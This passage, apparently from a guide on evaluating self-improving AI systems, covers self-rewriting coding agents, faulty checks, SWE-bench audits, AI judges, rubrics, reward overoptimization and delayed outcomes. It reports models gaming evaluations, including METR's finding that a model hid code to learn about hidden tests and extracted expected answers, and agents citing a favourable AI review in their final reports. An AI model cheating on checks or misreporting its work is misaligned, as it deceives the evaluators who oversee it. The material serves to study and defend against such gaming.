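Zhang and colleagues also tested the best agent under conditions it had not evolved in. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved harness solved 59.5% of tasks and the original harness solved 19%. The gain was much smaller for an agent evolved only on Polyglot, which solved 24.5% of tasks on SWE-bench, compared with 20% for the starting agent. The improvements were real, but some were specific to the benchmark used to select them.

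The design assumes that an agent that is better at fixing bugs will also be better at rewriting itself. This is plausible in programming, where both are coding tasks, but an agent that scores well may still produce descendants that perform poorly. Ren and colleagues describe a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that tries to measure an agent's ability to improve itself directly, by judging how well its whole line of descendants performs.

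### Hyperagents outside coding

Outside programming, the assumption is much weaker, because getting better at reviewing papers doesn't make an agent better at editing code. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) responded in *Hyperagents* by making the improvement procedure editable too. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that can rewrite the whole program, including itself. In the original Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the step that turns failures into instructions for the next change, and the system could not alter it.

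In coding, hyperagents improved from 0.084 to 0.267 on the full Polyglot benchmark, about as much as the original machine did. Two other tasks were in areas with no ready-made test suite. In one, the agent read a machine-learning paper and predicted whether a conference had accepted it. In the other, it wrote a reward function for a simulated four-legged robot, the robot trained on that reward, and the evaluator measured what the robot had learned. The agents practised writing rewards for walking forward, and in the final test they had to write one that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible. The scores below are medians of five runs on held-out tasks.

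| | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Same machine, adapted to the task by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Existing solution made by people | 0.630 | 0.348 |

Hyperagents clearly beat the original machine, but their lead over the hand-adapted version was not statistically significant. The results therefore show that hyperagents replaced some human engineering, but not that they surpassed it. In the robot task, hyperagents usually found rewards that made the robot jump, while the hand-adapted version often got stuck on rewards for standing tall.

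The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review overstates how much the agent's reviewing improved. Zhang and colleagues point out that the starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning the format. Random guessing is a better baseline. The accuracy and acceptance figures in the system's own notes imply that about half the papers in its working set had been accepted, so guessing would score about 0.5 on that set.

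The evaluator measured only agreement with past decisions, so an agent that had learned a conference's prejudices would score well. Zhang and colleagues say they were not testing whether the agents write good reviews.

They then moved hyperagents trained on those two tasks to a new one, grading solutions to Olympiad maths problems. After 50 rounds with the meta agent held fixed, the transferred hyperagents produced graders that scored 0.630, while the untrained meta agent produced nothing above 0.0 in the median run. Most of the benefit came from the transferred meta agent, which had built a memory and a way of tracking scores across versions. But the starting grader again failed on format. When the full system ran for 200 rounds, it reached 0.610 from scratch and 0.640 with the transfer, a difference that was not significant. The transfer seems to speed up early progress more than it raises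 the final score.

In the clearest result, though a smaller one, hyperagents started from an existing grader that already worked and raised its accuracy on the full benchmark from 0.561 to 0.601. The grader's average error hardly changed.

In all the main experiments, hyperagents could not edit the evaluator or the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues also tried letting the system rewrite that rule. According to The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving*, the system's rules beat random choice but not the rule people had designed.

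### The arithmetic of a faulty check

A check can reject correct work (a *false negative*) or pass incorrect work (a *false positive*). Even modest error rates can make a pass much weaker evidence that the work is correct.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 problems and gets 100 right. The check rejects 10% of correct answers and passes 5% of wrong ones.

- Of the 100 correct answers, 90 pass.
- Of the 900 wrong answers, 45 pass.
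- In total 135 answers pass, a rate of 13.5%, and two thirds of them are right.

A check that passes only 5% of bad answers therefore produces a set of passes that is one-third bad, because there are so many bad answers. The effect is worse on harder problems. If the model had solved 10 of the 1,000, only about 15% of the passes would be right.

Now suppose that training teaches the model to write wrong answers that pass more often, so that 30% of them do. The check then passes 270 wrong answers along with the 90 correct ones. The pass rate almost triples, from 13.5% to 36%, but the model still solves 100 problems and only a quarter of the passes are right.

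*Rate or Fate?* (2026) asks when errors like these merely slow learning and when they reverse it. The answer depends on a single number:

J = 1 − (false positive rate) − (false negative rate)

J is the chance that a correct answer passes the check minus the chance that a wrong one does. If J is above zero, correct answers earn more on average, and the check's errors mostly affect how long training takes. In experiments on programming tasks with artificial checking errors, the boundary was at zero, as predicted.

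In the example, J falls from 0.85 to 0.60, so by this measure training should still have worked. But J is an average over all wrong answers. Suppose the 270 wrong answers that passed all used one trick, and that the trick always works. An answer with the trick then always gets a reward of 1, while correct answers average 0.9 because the check rejects some of them. Training favours the higher reward, so it favours the trick over solving the problem.

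This fits Gupta and Joshi's finding, across 58 studies of faulty checks, that the structure of the errors matters more than their number. Random errors mostly slow learning, although with a fixed training budget they also lower final accuracy. Errors that the model can learn to trigger can make training stall or collapse, sometimes even when they are rare at the start. The errors also change as the model improves, so a check measured in March may have a different error rate by June. Researchers have tested most of the proposed remedies on only one kind of error, and it is unclear how well they handle a mixture.

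*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives conditions under which the reward rises while correctness falls. It also proves that the data available during training are in general not enough to detect wrong answers that pass the check. Right and wrong answers that pass are both recorded as a 1. In Skalse and colleagues' terms, the check is hackable, and the training scores cannot show whether the model is hacking it. Moya and colleagues therefore propose auditing some of the answers for actual correctness and using the results to correct the training signal. In their experiments, which included a language model, auditing only some of the answers reduced the errors that passed the check and increased correctness.

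### Two audits of SWE-bench

Real test suites make both kinds of error. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the benchmark that guided the Darwin Gödel Machine. Three experts had screened each problem in 2024, and Zhang and colleagues chose the benchmark on the understanding that every task was solvable.

By early 2026 progress on the benchmark had slowed, with the best score moving from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI took the 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

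- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests demanded details that the task never mentioned. One imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used any other name failed immediately.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered extra features. One task described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

That is about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. An honest solver would therefore struggle to score far above 84%, and the best models already scored 81%.

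Some models passed faulty problems anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors had considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that was missing from the task but appeared in the project's published release notes. All the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts from memory, so a rising score could reflect how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training.

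The audit started from problems that a model failed, so it was well suited to finding tests that are too strict but not tests that are too lenient. A second audit looked for both in SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. The best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by researchers judged 200 of these to be broken, while human engineers judged 249 to be broken, or 34% of the benchmark. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

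This time the faults included tests that checked too little, so incomplete fixes could pass. Engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents chose it in 4.1%. AI reviewers seem to have been worse at noticing what a test had left out, so automated audits may miss more of these faults. Also, if 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and a model passes 80% of all the tasks, the broken tasks it passed must make up at least 10% of the benchmark.

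The faulty tests don't invalidate the Darwin Gödel Machine's result, because its scores were well below the ceiling and the comparison runs faced the same tests. They are a more serious problem near the top of a benchmark, where a loop has few real improvements left to make but can still raise its score by guessing what the tests require.

### What counts as a pass

Even with sound tests, somebody has to decide how to treat a pass that a model got by breaking the rules. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The test consists of over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

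In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these runs:

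| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Each of these rules has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, which nobody knows. Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Counting them as successes gives credit for finding a loophole. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement, and relied on other benchmarks and on the general trend when it judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals. It also thinks that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.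 (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says that this changed none of its conclusions.)

In August 2026, METR reported on a separate incident in which agents under evaluation seemed motivated mainly by an interest in how their work was scored.

An improvement loop that counts runs involving cheating as passes will train on them or keep the versions of the system that produce them, whereas in a one-off measurement, counting them as passes changes only the reported score. A loop should therefore count these runs as failures, even though that may understate what the model can do.

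### Choices for a builder

Builders usually protect a check by hiding some tests from the system and accepting an update only if it passes those too. The system must also have no way to access the hidden tests, as the GPT-5.6 Sol runs show. It helps to run them on a separate machine, return only the verdict and limit the number of attempts, since every verdict reveals a little about the tests. Zhang and colleagues kept the final test tasks away from their hyperagents and noted that this prevents leaks but doesn't stop an agent from gaming the score it trains on. Hidden tests also become less reliable when a loop uses them to choose among many candidates.

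A second check can help a lot, provided it fails in different ways from the first. In the example of 1,000 answers, suppose two checks have the same error rates but make their mistakes independently. Only 0.25% of the wrong answers get past both, so about 2 wrong answers pass along with 81 right ones, and 97% of the passes are right. But 19 correct answers fail instead of 10. If the same person wrote both checks and forgot the same case twice, the second adds almost nothing. A test suite combined with a limit on which files the agent may edit is usually better than two test suites.

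The most direct way to guard against false passes is to have people read some of the passing answers, and they don't need to read many. In the example, a reviewer who read 20 random passes would find about 13 correct answers before the model learned its trick and about 5 afterwards.

Reading failed answers is much less efficient. In the original example, only 10 of the 865 failed answers were correct, so a reviewer would have to read nearly 90 to find a correct one. It is easier to run the check on work that experts have already approved, preferably several correct solutions in different styles, and see whether it rejects any.

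Most of these failures leave a recognisable sign:

| Failure | Sign | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The check rejects good work | Several strong systems fail the same task with the same error | Run the check on approved solutions |
| The check passes bad work | The visible score rises while the hidden score stays flat | Read a random sample of passes |
| The system reached the tests or answers | Sudden success on the longest tasks | Read the transcripts of surprising passes |
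| The model saw the answers in training | Solutions contain details the task never gave | Write new tasks of the same kind |
| The score gives no direction | Nearly all candidates get the same score | Give credit for near misses |

Suppose the support company's resolution check passes a ticket when the customer doesn't write back within two days. An update raises the pass rate from 70% to 85%, and nothing in the weekly figures looks wrong. A team member reads 20 of the newly closed tickets and finds that in eight of them the customer had given up. The company should reject the update and repair the check before the loop runs again, because each new round would favour versions that make customers give up sooner.

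## AI judges and rubrics for work without an exact check

No exact check exists for whether a reply was dismissive, and the support company's staff can read only a sample of its 2,000 weekly conversations. An AI judge is the usual substitute for a human reader.

### How a judge becomes a reward

A developer can turn a general-purpose language model into a judge by giving it the task, the work and an instruction such as "rate this reply from 1 to 10". The developer can also train a *reward model*, a language model that outputs a single number, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer.

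In training, the judge's score replaces the 1 or 0 from a pass/fail check. Graded scores help on tasks where every answer would pass or every answer would fail, because the model can still learn from the differences in score.

These methods assume that judging work is easier than doing it. Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLibra*, argue that it is often much easier for agent tasks, because the agent has to make a long series of decisions while the judge only has to classify the finished record. That is plausible when the task is to put a particular phone in a shopping basket, but less obvious for a research proposal, where spotting the flaw may take as much expertise as designing the experiment.

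### Turning one verdict into several questions

A judge giving a single score from 1 to 10 has to decide what counts, so a rubric breaks that decision into questions with clearer answers. One medical question in *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with severely acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because rapid correction is dangerous. The rubric has separate criteria for using the formula, recommending about 150 and explaining why the first dose is only partial.

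If a rubric gives points for recommending a dose of about 150, a judge that knows little medicine can still check whether an answer does so. The medical expertise is in the rubric, so the reward can only be as good as the rubric writer's knowledge. Under this rubric, a doctor who made a sound case for a different dose would lose points.

If criterion j has weight wⱼ, and cⱼ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

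r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

With one criterion and an exact check, this is the pass/fail reward again. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls, which they phrase as things the answer avoids. Suppose the support company uses these weights for a customer who was charged twice:

| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
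|---|---|---|---|
| Says whether the second charge was a mistake | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Says when the refund will arrive | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Apologises for the trouble | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Avoids blaming the customer | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **0.90** | **0.41** |

Reply B is useless to the customer but still scores 0.41, mostly for not being rude. This does little harm in training that compares answers to the same prompt, because Reply A scores much higher. It would matter if the company accepted every reply above a fixed threshold.

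### Training on rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, about 20,000 science prompts. Larger models wrote the rubrics with access to reference answers, and the rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria each. The model being trained wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and a small model, GPT-4o-mini, judged them. In one version, the judge checked each criterion separately and a formula combined the results. In another, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score. This second version worked best.

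Compared with a judge that scored answers without a rubric, the best rubric method did up to 31% better on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians. It did up to 7% better on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. (Both figures are relative improvements.) A further experiment compared several sources of reward on 1,000 HealthBench conversations kept out of training:

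| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's score alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's score, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| AI-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

A reference answer or a rubric alone added about 8 points, and the two together added 12. So a company that has good past answers but no rubrics could get much of the benefit by showing those answers to the judge. A generic rubric, with the same criteria for every prompt, did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. Weighting the criteria by importance made little difference, and removing the importance labels raised the score slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%.

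The HealthBench gains probably overstate the real improvement, because GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and evaluation. A model that had learned to exploit that judge's mistakes would score well in both. GPQA-Diamond has an answer key, so the smaller gain there is better evidence that the model improved.

In a test by Gunjal and colleagues, rubrics also made judges of every size more accurate, and the smallest judges improved most. The test paired each of about 3,000 answers that practitioners had approved with an altered version, and measured how often judges preferred the original.

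More recent work combines rubrics with exact checks. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), one group used exact checks for problems with a definite answer and rubrics for open-ended questions. The group found that the combination worked better than either one alone.

### Known biases

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early study of AI judges, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues described three biases, although they were unsure about the third.

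*Position bias* means that the order of two answers affects which one the judge prefers. The remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and count it as a tie if the verdict changes.

*Length bias* is the tendency to score longer answers higher even when the extra text adds nothing. Gunjal and colleagues note that reward models trained on human preferences tend to respond to length and formatting quirks. Rubrics should reduce this, since padding adds no points unless it meets another criterion, but a long answer that mentions everything has more chances to meet one. A simple test is to pad some answers with repetition and see whether their scores rise.

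*Self-preference* is a tendency to favour the judge's own outputs, or those of closely related models. It is a particular risk in an improvement loop, where the same model often writes and judges the work. A judge from another developer helps, though models trained on similar data may share blind spots. (Systems that train their own judge raise further problems.)

### Scoring the answer or the steps

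*Outcome scoring* grades only the final result, while *process scoring* grades each step. Their scores differ when a maths solution contains two errors that cancel out, or when a support agent gives the right answer after opening another customer's account.

The early experiments were in maths. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) found that feedback on the reasoning steps and feedback on the final answer led to similar accuracy on grade-school problems, but that fewer correct answers came from faulty reasoning when the feedback was on the steps. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023), people labelled individual steps in solutions to harder competition problems. A reward model trained on those labels was better at picking correct solutions than one trained on final answers.

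The main obstacle has been cost, because one solution can need dozens of labels. Researchers have since generated step labels by automated search and built reward models that reason in writing before they score a step. Gunjal and colleagues say these methods improve performance but still consider annotation expensive. Rubrics are a compromise, because a few of their criteria can cover the reasoning. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes maths rubrics that penalise spurious steps that a final-answer check would miss.

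Process scoring also creates a new way to cheat. If every approved step earns 0.1, an agent can earn an extra point by adding ten harmless steps. Scoring the whole run by its worst step removes that incentive, but a single mistaken verdict can then determine the score.

### How far a judge can be pushed

A judge that agrees with people may stop doing so once a system has trained against it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this happens. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences. They then optimised answers against a proxy and tracked the gold score, which they treated as true quality.

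The simplest way to optimise is *best-of-n*: write n answers and keep the one that the proxy scores highest. The distance from the starting model is the KL divergence, a measure of how much the distribution of answers has changed. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of this divergence, true quality follows

R = d(a − bd)

where quality starts at zero, a is the initial rate of improvement and b reflects how badly the proxy misleads. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, true quality peaks at d = a/2b = 5 and is back at its starting level at d = 10:

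| d | True quality R | Answers needed per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 6 |
| 2 | 1.6 | About 150 |
| 3 | 2.1 | About 22,000 |
| 5 | 2.5 | About 200 billion |
| 10 | 0 | About 7 × 10⁴³ |

With a judge this good, nobody would reach the peak by best-of-n. If b is 0.2, however, the peak comes at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it for n up to 60,000, where d is about 3.2. The last two rows of the table are therefore beyond the range they tested.

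Reinforcement learning can move a model much further from its starting point, and its formula is R = d(a − b log d), with different constants. It also moves the model further for the same improvement, so a limit on d that is safe for one method can't be applied to the other. Penalizing distance stopped the process earlier but didn't give higher true quality at any given distance, though this may have depended on the settings. Larger proxies and more data helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance.

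Regressional Goodhart with ordinary random noise can't explain these curves, because it would only make the gains smaller than expected. Since true quality fell, Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise had an unusual distribution or another mechanism was involved.

Two later studies tested the curve in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted results from these methods, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not fix the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

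Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the limit depends on the amount of preference data. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grew roughly with

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence allowed. The formula explained 97–99% of the variation. Once K passes roughly log M, further optimisation has nothing left to gain and risks doing harm. More data raises the ceiling very slowly: going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the ceiling by about 41%.

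All three studies used an AI model in place of human judgement, so the constants may not apply to real people. The general shape of the results is well supported and suggests that a fixed judge will become inadequate for a self-improving system after enough updates.

### Judging without outside information

In some loops, the model criticises and revises its own work without test results or new facts. DeVilling (2025), in *The Mirror Loop*, ran the ten-round self-critique experiment mentioned earlier, using small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection. The amount of change per round fell by 55% on average, with a drop of 84% for Anthropic's model and 37% for Google's. In half of the 144 sequences, the model got one outside check, such as a calculation, and the amount of change then rose by 28%.

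An answer should stop changing once it is correct, but accuracy on the arithmetic and code tasks stayed flat or fell slightly, so the models had settled on their mistakes. The 28% rise is weaker evidence, because new information in the prompt would change the text whether or not it improved the answer. The study is also a preprint by one researcher, and its models were small even by 2025 standards.

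Chen and colleagues cite a study of literary translation with nine models, in which revision improved fluency and style more reliably than faithfulness to the original. They add that nearly all new systems base their critique on an outside signal, such as running the code or looking up a source. Self-criticism seems to work best when a model checks its answer against explicit requirements, such as a word limit.

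Research proposals are harder to judge because nobody has run the experiment yet. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 proposals taken from papers submitted to the ICLR conference, with the results removed. Based on the original reviewers' soundness scores, 641 were sound and 458 were not. Twelve models then judged whether each experiment could properly test its hypothesis.

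| Average over twelve models | Unsound proposals approved | Sound proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 74.0% | 91.8% |
| Told to reject unless clearly strong | 19.9% | 36.2% |

Under the standard instructions, about 37% of the approved proposals were unsound, compared with 42% of all proposals, so approval was only slightly better than no screening. The stricter instructions mostly raised the threshold for approval. The gap between the approval rates for sound and unsound proposals was 18 points under the standard instructions and 16 under the strict ones. GPT-5.4, the most balanced model under the standard instructions, rejected every proposal under the strict ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 improved.

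The reviewers had seen the full papers, including the results, so their scores might be an unfair standard. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 researchers to judge 327 of the proposals without the results. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound. A system that looked up related literature approved about as many.

The proposals' content did affect the models' judgments. When Ho and colleagues replaced the datasets and metrics in 100 sound proposals with ones from an unrelated field, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. In the examples they examined, models sometimes identified the real weakness but still approved the proposal because the rest looked thorough. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, and the same error rates may not apply to them.

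Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on the whole research process. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days, $3,000 in model credits and computing time for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would. They rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6, although the agents had done all the engineering. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways.

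The agents could request AI reviews as they worked. In fifteen rounds, the built-in reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts, such as that the test cases were hand-picked. But it listed these alongside a lot of minor complaints, and the agents gave serious and minor points similar weight. They mostly added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. One outside AI reviewer was more lenient, and both agents cited its favourable verdict in their final reports.

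Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. SoundnessBench shows that some models do reject everything under strict instructions. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that AI reviewers can recognise bad research. The human graders also knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own preferred approach to each question. The experiment still suggests a practical use for rubric weights, which could show an agent which objection is serious enough to reject the paper.

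### Deriving criteria from comments

People often find it easier to say what annoyed them than to write a rubric. *AutoLibra* turns such comments into criteria:

1. A person reads the record of an agent's run and writes a comment, which takes less than five minutes.
2. A language model splits the comment into separate points and links each to what the agent did. "Consistent itinerary, but it froze at the end" becomes one positive and one negative point.
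3. Another model groups similar points into criteria, each with a definition and examples of good and bad behaviour.
4. A judge marks each run as good, bad or not applicable on every criterion.
5. A model compares these marks with people's comments, including some kept out of the earlier steps.

The comparison measures *coverage*, the share of people's points that the judge's marks match, and *redundancy*, the share of the judge's marks that no person mentioned. Zhu and colleagues look for criteria with high coverage and, among those, low redundancy. With 80 commented runs per task, six to ten criteria were usually enough. Coverage reached 88% for web browsing but only 60% for social role-play, where the situations varied more. Removing concrete examples cut coverage by up to 30% on one task.

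Human reviewers agreed with the models' work in steps 2, 4 and 5 at least 90% of the time on average. Nobody checked the grouping in step 3 directly, because it would have taken too long.

Zhu and colleagues used the derived criteria to revise an agent's instructions for a puzzle game. Before each of three stages, they collected comments on 18 runs, covering only 6 of the 40 tasks. The success rate over all 40 tasks rose by about 20%, although they never targeted success itself. The rate dipped in the last stage, when the agent began to overthink.

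The method can only find what people notice and mention. It missed some rare social behaviours and any fault that didn't show in the text of the run. The support company could easily get a criterion from comments such as "it asked for my order number three times", but somebody would have to add criteria by hand for problems that customers don't notice, such as a privacy breach.

### Testing a judge before trusting it

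The basic test of an AI judge is whether it agrees with experts who haven't seen its scores. The sample needs plenty of both good and bad work, and the results for each should be reported separately, because a judge that approved every SoundnessBench proposal would still be right 58% of the time. Experts also disagree with each other. Kirgis and colleagues note that when the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A judge that matches one expert 80% of the time may therefore agree with that expert about as often as a second expert would.

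Planting errors tests whether the judge detects specific faults. Some should be subtle, since GPT-5.4 caught almost every mismatched dataset but approved 35% of the proposals with naturally occurring flaws. Real mistakes from old versions of the system are a good source of errors to plant.

Both tests need to be repeated on fresh outputs as the system trains, because of the over-optimisation curve. Suppose the support company's staff pick 100 good replies and 100 poor ones, and the judge passes 90 of the good ones and 15 of the poor ones. Eight updates later, the staff pick another 100 of each from recent replies. The judge still passes 90 of the good ones, but now passes 55 of the poor ones. Nearly every reply now opens with an apology and a summary of the complaint, and the judge counts that as dealing with the problem. The company needs a new criterion, such as whether the reply says what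 will happen next and when. It can use the 55 poor replies that passed as planted errors to test that criterion.

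## Outcomes that arrive weeks or months later

A new criterion may keep the judge useful for a few more updates. But the company wants customers to stay, and nobody can tell from the text of a reply whether a customer will, so the company has to wait and see who leaves.

Late outcomes are usually closer to the true objective than a check or a judge's score. For example, a pupil can enjoy a lesson but remember none of it at the exam. Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, argue that immediate satisfaction may miss long-term learning, safety and other later consequences, and that AI systems remain less reliable where feedback is delayed or only partly visible. Late outcomes are still proxies, though. Customer retention, for example, includes people who stay because they signed a twelve-month contract.

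Late outcomes are also hard to learn from because the agent is only one of their causes. Customer retention, for example, also depends on rivals' prices and customers' budgets. Random assignment solves part of this problem. If the company gives a random half of its customers the old version and the other half the new one, a rival's price cut affects both halves. The two halves will still differ by chance, and only a large number of customers reduces that difference.

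### Credit over many steps

A late outcome is also a single result that comes after many actions. The problem of working out which actions caused it is called *credit assignment*.

Suppose the agent takes 500 steps to handle a complicated billing dispute, counting every message, lookup and tool call, and its only reward is a 1 at the end if the customer stays. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, that reward adds only 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066, to the discounted return at the start, so almost any immediate gain would outweigh it.

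A factor of 0.999 raises the weight to about 0.61, and a factor of 1 removes the shrinkage. But with a factor of 1, a simple learning method gives every step the same credit. If the agent misread the invoice at step 3 and did everything else well, the lost customer counts against all 500 steps. The method can eventually separate the misreading from the sensible steps, but only after many runs, because sensible steps also appear in successes while the misreading appears mostly in failures.

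A common remedy is to train a second model, called a value function, to predict at each step how the run will end. If the predicted chance of keeping the customer falls from 0.8 to 0.7 after a curt message, that message gets a credit of −0.1 straight away. The value function still has to learn from the same late, noisy outcomes.

### How long one verdict takes

An acceptance gate that relies on retention needs enough customers to tell a real change from luck. A standard rule of thumb for comparing two versions is

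n = 16p(1 − p)/δ²

where n is the number of customers per version (each group is an "arm" of the test), p is the current retention rate and δ is the smallest change worth detecting. The 16 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true change of that size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none.

The invented company keeps 80% of its customers for 90 days. Raising that rate by one percentage point is worthwhile because the company would keep 20 more of each week's 2,000 customers, or about 1,000 more a year. To detect an increase of that size, it needs 16 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.01² = 25,600 customers per arm.

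| Change in retention | Customers per arm | Weeks to enrol both arms | Weeks to a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 25,600 | 26 | 38 |
| 2 points | 6,400 | 6 | 19 |
| 5 points | 1,024 | 1 | 14 |

The last column adds the 90-day wait for the final customer. A loop that waits for each result before trying the next change would get about four results in three years. The company could get two results a year by enrolling customers for the next test during the wait, but it would have to choose the next change without knowing whether the previous one worked.

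Both versions must also stay fixed for those 26 weeks, during which a weekly loop would have produced 26 more. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, note that many long experiments have one arm that keeps changing, so the result measures the combined effect of a whole sequence of changes. That may suit the support company, which could leave a small group of customers on January's version and compare them with everyone else in December. This would show whether the loop as a whole was helping, but not which updates were responsible.

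### Predicting the outcome early

Companies with far more customers have the same problem, and mostly they predict the late outcome instead of waiting for it. Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang (2026), in *The Surrogate Index*, set out how to combine several early measurements, or surrogates, into one prediction:

1. Take old records that contain the early measurements S, the late outcome Y and whatever was known about each customer beforehand, X.
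2. Fit a model μ(S, X) that predicts Y from S and X. This prediction is the surrogate index.
3. Run the new experiment only until S is available.
4. Compute μ(S, X) for each customer in the experiment. With random assignment, the estimated long-term effect is the average index in the new arm minus the average in the old arm.

Suppose the support company uses a single surrogate, whether the customer logs in during the second week after the conversation. In its old records, 80% of customers did, and 84% of those customers stayed for 90 days, compared with 64% of the rest, so overall retention was 80%. An update then raises second-week logins from 80% to 85%. The index predicts retention of 0.85 × 84 + 0.15 × 64 = 81%, a gain of one point. Detecting a five-point change in logins takes only 1,024 customers per arm, so the company gets a result in about three weeks instead of 38.

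*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) restates the three assumptions behind the method:

- *Unconfoundedness*: within the experiment, nothing hidden affects both which version a customer gets and how that customer behaves. Random assignment takes care of this.
- *Surrogacy*: once S and X are known, the version a customer got provides no further information about Y. The update can affect retention only through logins.
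- *Comparability*: the relationship between S, X and Y is the same in the old records as in the new experiment.

The 25-fold saving in customers depends on the second and third assumptions. Suppose the update raised logins by replacing answers with a link to the customer's account page. The extra step annoys people, and retention falls by two points among both those who log in and those who don't. True retention is then 0.85 × 82 + 0.15 × 62 = 79%, a point lower than before the update, even though the index rises by a point.

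This is the *surrogate paradox*. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a second way it can arise, when a hidden factor affects both the early and late outcomes. For example, customers with busy teams may log in more and also stay longer, even though logging in doesn't make anyone stay. An index built from old records will then overestimate how much extra logins improve retention, even if the update has no other effect on retention. Adding more early measurements makes surrogacy more plausible but doesn't remove a hidden cause.

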